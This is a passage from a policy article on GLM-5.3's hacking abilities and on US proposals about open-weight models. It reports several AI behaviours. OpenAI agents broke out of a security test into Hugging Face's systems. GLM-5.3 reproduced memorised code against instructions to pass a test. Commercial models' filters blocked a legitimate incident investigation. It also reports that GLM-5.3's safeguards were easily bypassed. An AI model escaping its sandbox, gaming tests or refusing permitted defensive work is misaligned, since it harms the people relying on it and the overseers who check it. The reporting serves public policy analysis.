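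Z.ai argued for releasing the weights anyway, saying that small security teams and volunteer programmers need good tools as much as large companies do. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. These are real benefits if the figures are right, although the company could have provided the scanning without publishing the weights.

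### What testers found

On 29 September Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, but failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they added that defenders could use the model too.

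*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference, about 12% compared with 14%, could be due to chance. Kumari also reports that on a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. In another experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

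An open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview at this task less than five months after Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too risky for general release. Anthropic had given trusted defenders early access, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Z.ai gave its vetted security partners much less time, only two weeks, though everyone else had also had months of warning that models like this were coming.

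Anthropic stood to gain from showing that a cheap competitor was dangerous, and it was planning to list its shares, as Ahmed (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But other testers support the main finding. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In October the security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had refused none of 13 multi-stage attacks and had completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

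Z.ai did not immediately respond when a reporter asked about Irregular's results. Irregular also found a problem unrelated to hacking. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, which let it reach correct answers while breaking the rules of the test.

There is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, but it is less clear how much harm its release adds. The most relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2, which people could already download, and GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking. But laboratory tests cannot show how many attackers will use the model or how many would have succeeded without it. In August the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but this does not establish how much the agents helped.

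The model is also too large to run on a laptop. Its 753 billion weights, at one byte each, need more memory than five of Nvidia's H200 chips provide. A server with eight of those chips would cost about $24 an hour at $3 per chip-hour. That would deter many amateurs, but not a criminal group that expects a ransom. Some people can avoid the expense by using the smaller version or a commercial host.

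### Hugging Face's investigation

Supporters of open weights have a good example from July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team had to work through more than 17,000 events left by the attackers. The team first tried commercial American models, but their safeguards stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. CBS News reports that the filters on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the investigation as an attempt to build an exploit.

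The team used GLM-5.2 instead, reconstructed the intrusion within hours and kept the sensitive evidence on its own computers, according to Townhall's *America Won’t Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026), an opinion column against restrictions.

The case shows that a safeguard can block legitimate work as well as allow harmful work, because a filter cannot easily distinguish an investigator reading malicious code from a criminal writing it. Hugging Face could not wait for Anthropic to adjust its filters during an emergency. Closed weights also do not guarantee control, since the agents that broke in were running on a model that OpenAI kept private.

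The Hugging Face case does not show that developers should publish their strongest models. GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading closed models and was still good enough, so a policy that allowed only older or weaker open models might have served Hugging Face just as well. A company with a closed model could also approve security teams in advance and give them a less restricted version. That would have solved the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send private evidence to another company.

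Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some companies offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

One successful investigation is not enough to show whether defenders benefit more than attackers overall. Defenders have more reason than attackers to publicise their successes, and Hugging Face had more reason than most defenders because its business is based on open models.

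### Proposals in Washington

**Testing before release.** Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He noted that some recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. Mandatory testing was still a proposal when he wrote, although he thought the Trump administration was moving towards it. The main objection is that American law does not bind Chinese developers. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

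Without a law, the British and American institutes could test Kimi K3 and warn people about it, but they could not stop its release. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service before it published the weights, and the institutes released their first results on 23 July, four days before the date Moonshot had set for the weights. A law could forbid American companies to host an untested Chinese model, which would reduce casual use, but people could still get copies abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would need China's cooperation to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited rules on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too.

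The Open-Source AI Leadership Act advanced in Congress in early September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would promote American open models and require the government to issue regular public warnings about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times, a Chinese state outlet, calls this a double standard that would divide a shared field in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. The outlet has an obvious interest in that criticism, but the bill does treat a model's nationality as a sign of its danger. The warnings may help businesses choose safer models, but they will not discourage attackers, who may use them to find dangerous ones.

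Others want the government to do more than promote what already exists. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the US government should make safer American open-weight models a national priority, and the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports calls for the United States to develop more open models. Safer models would protect honest users who switched to them, but attackers could keep using the less safe ones.

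**Export controls and sanctions.** The United States already limits sales of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants it to tighten the limits and stop smuggling. He argues that China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips. *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, argues more broadly that China's advanced models, many of them open-weight, are a growing threat to US security. GLM-5.3 is some evidence against relying on chip controls alone, because its hacking ability more than doubled on one test without a new pretraining run. Further training also needs chips, but a company that already has a strong base model can improve it a lot without pretraining another.

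The government has been more cautious about controlling weights that anyone can download. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in Mint that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau found no good case for restricting open models. In July the administration considered sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models. Sanctions could cut a lab off from American customers and suppliers but could not recall the weights it had already released.

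American AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition law when they cooperate on security threats, including distillation. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes that any company claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal dates from October and is not a bill.

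The models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and publishing them must not reveal too much of a company's commercial knowledge. The institute admits that the range of models meeting all these requirements is narrow. If every competitive model failed the evaluation, the companies might keep their legal protection and publish nothing, unless the law said otherwise.

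### What the proposals would mean for small labs

None of these proposals is aimed at a lab like EleutherAI. Its own models would be little help to an attacker, and a testing rule that covered only highly capable models would not apply to them. Ai2's Olmo 3 would probably be exempt too. The exemption is less certain when a lab modifies someone else's model, as Ai2 did when it built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama. A non-profit that fine-tuned GLM-5.3 for an experiment and published the result would be releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, even if the fine-tuning cost only a few hundred dollars. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the exemption depended on the lab or on the model.

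Small labs could lose more from rules that reduced their access to other companies' models. Researchers who want to examine a strong model's internals now depend largely on Chinese releases. If Hugging Face could no longer host those models, academics would find them harder to obtain lawfully. Broad limits on distillation would affect Ai2 directly, because it used GPT-4o to grade the answers in its training data. The July letter and Amodei both favour targeted measures, which ideally would not restrict that kind of research.

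Tighter chip controls would not affect American non-profits much. Their effect on MBZUAI, in Abu Dhabi, would depend on whether they applied only to China or to authoritarian governments in general, since Amodei refers to both. EleutherAI would struggle to comply with controls on weights if they ever covered models of the size it builds, because it develops its models on a public server with volunteers from many countries.

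The safe harbour could give interpretability researchers regular access to models much closer to Claude and ChatGPT than anything a non-profit can train. But companies could meet the condition by releasing only the weights, so researchers would still need Pythia or Olmo to trace a behaviour to its training data. Free corporate models might also make it harder for Ai2 to persuade a donor to fund the next Olmo.

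The Leadership Act would help non-profits only if its definition of a qualifying model included their models and promotion brought them users or money. The public computing and shared datasets requested in the July letter would help them more directly. This request is also one of the few in the letter that Amodei did not dispute, but it received far less attention than the argument over China.
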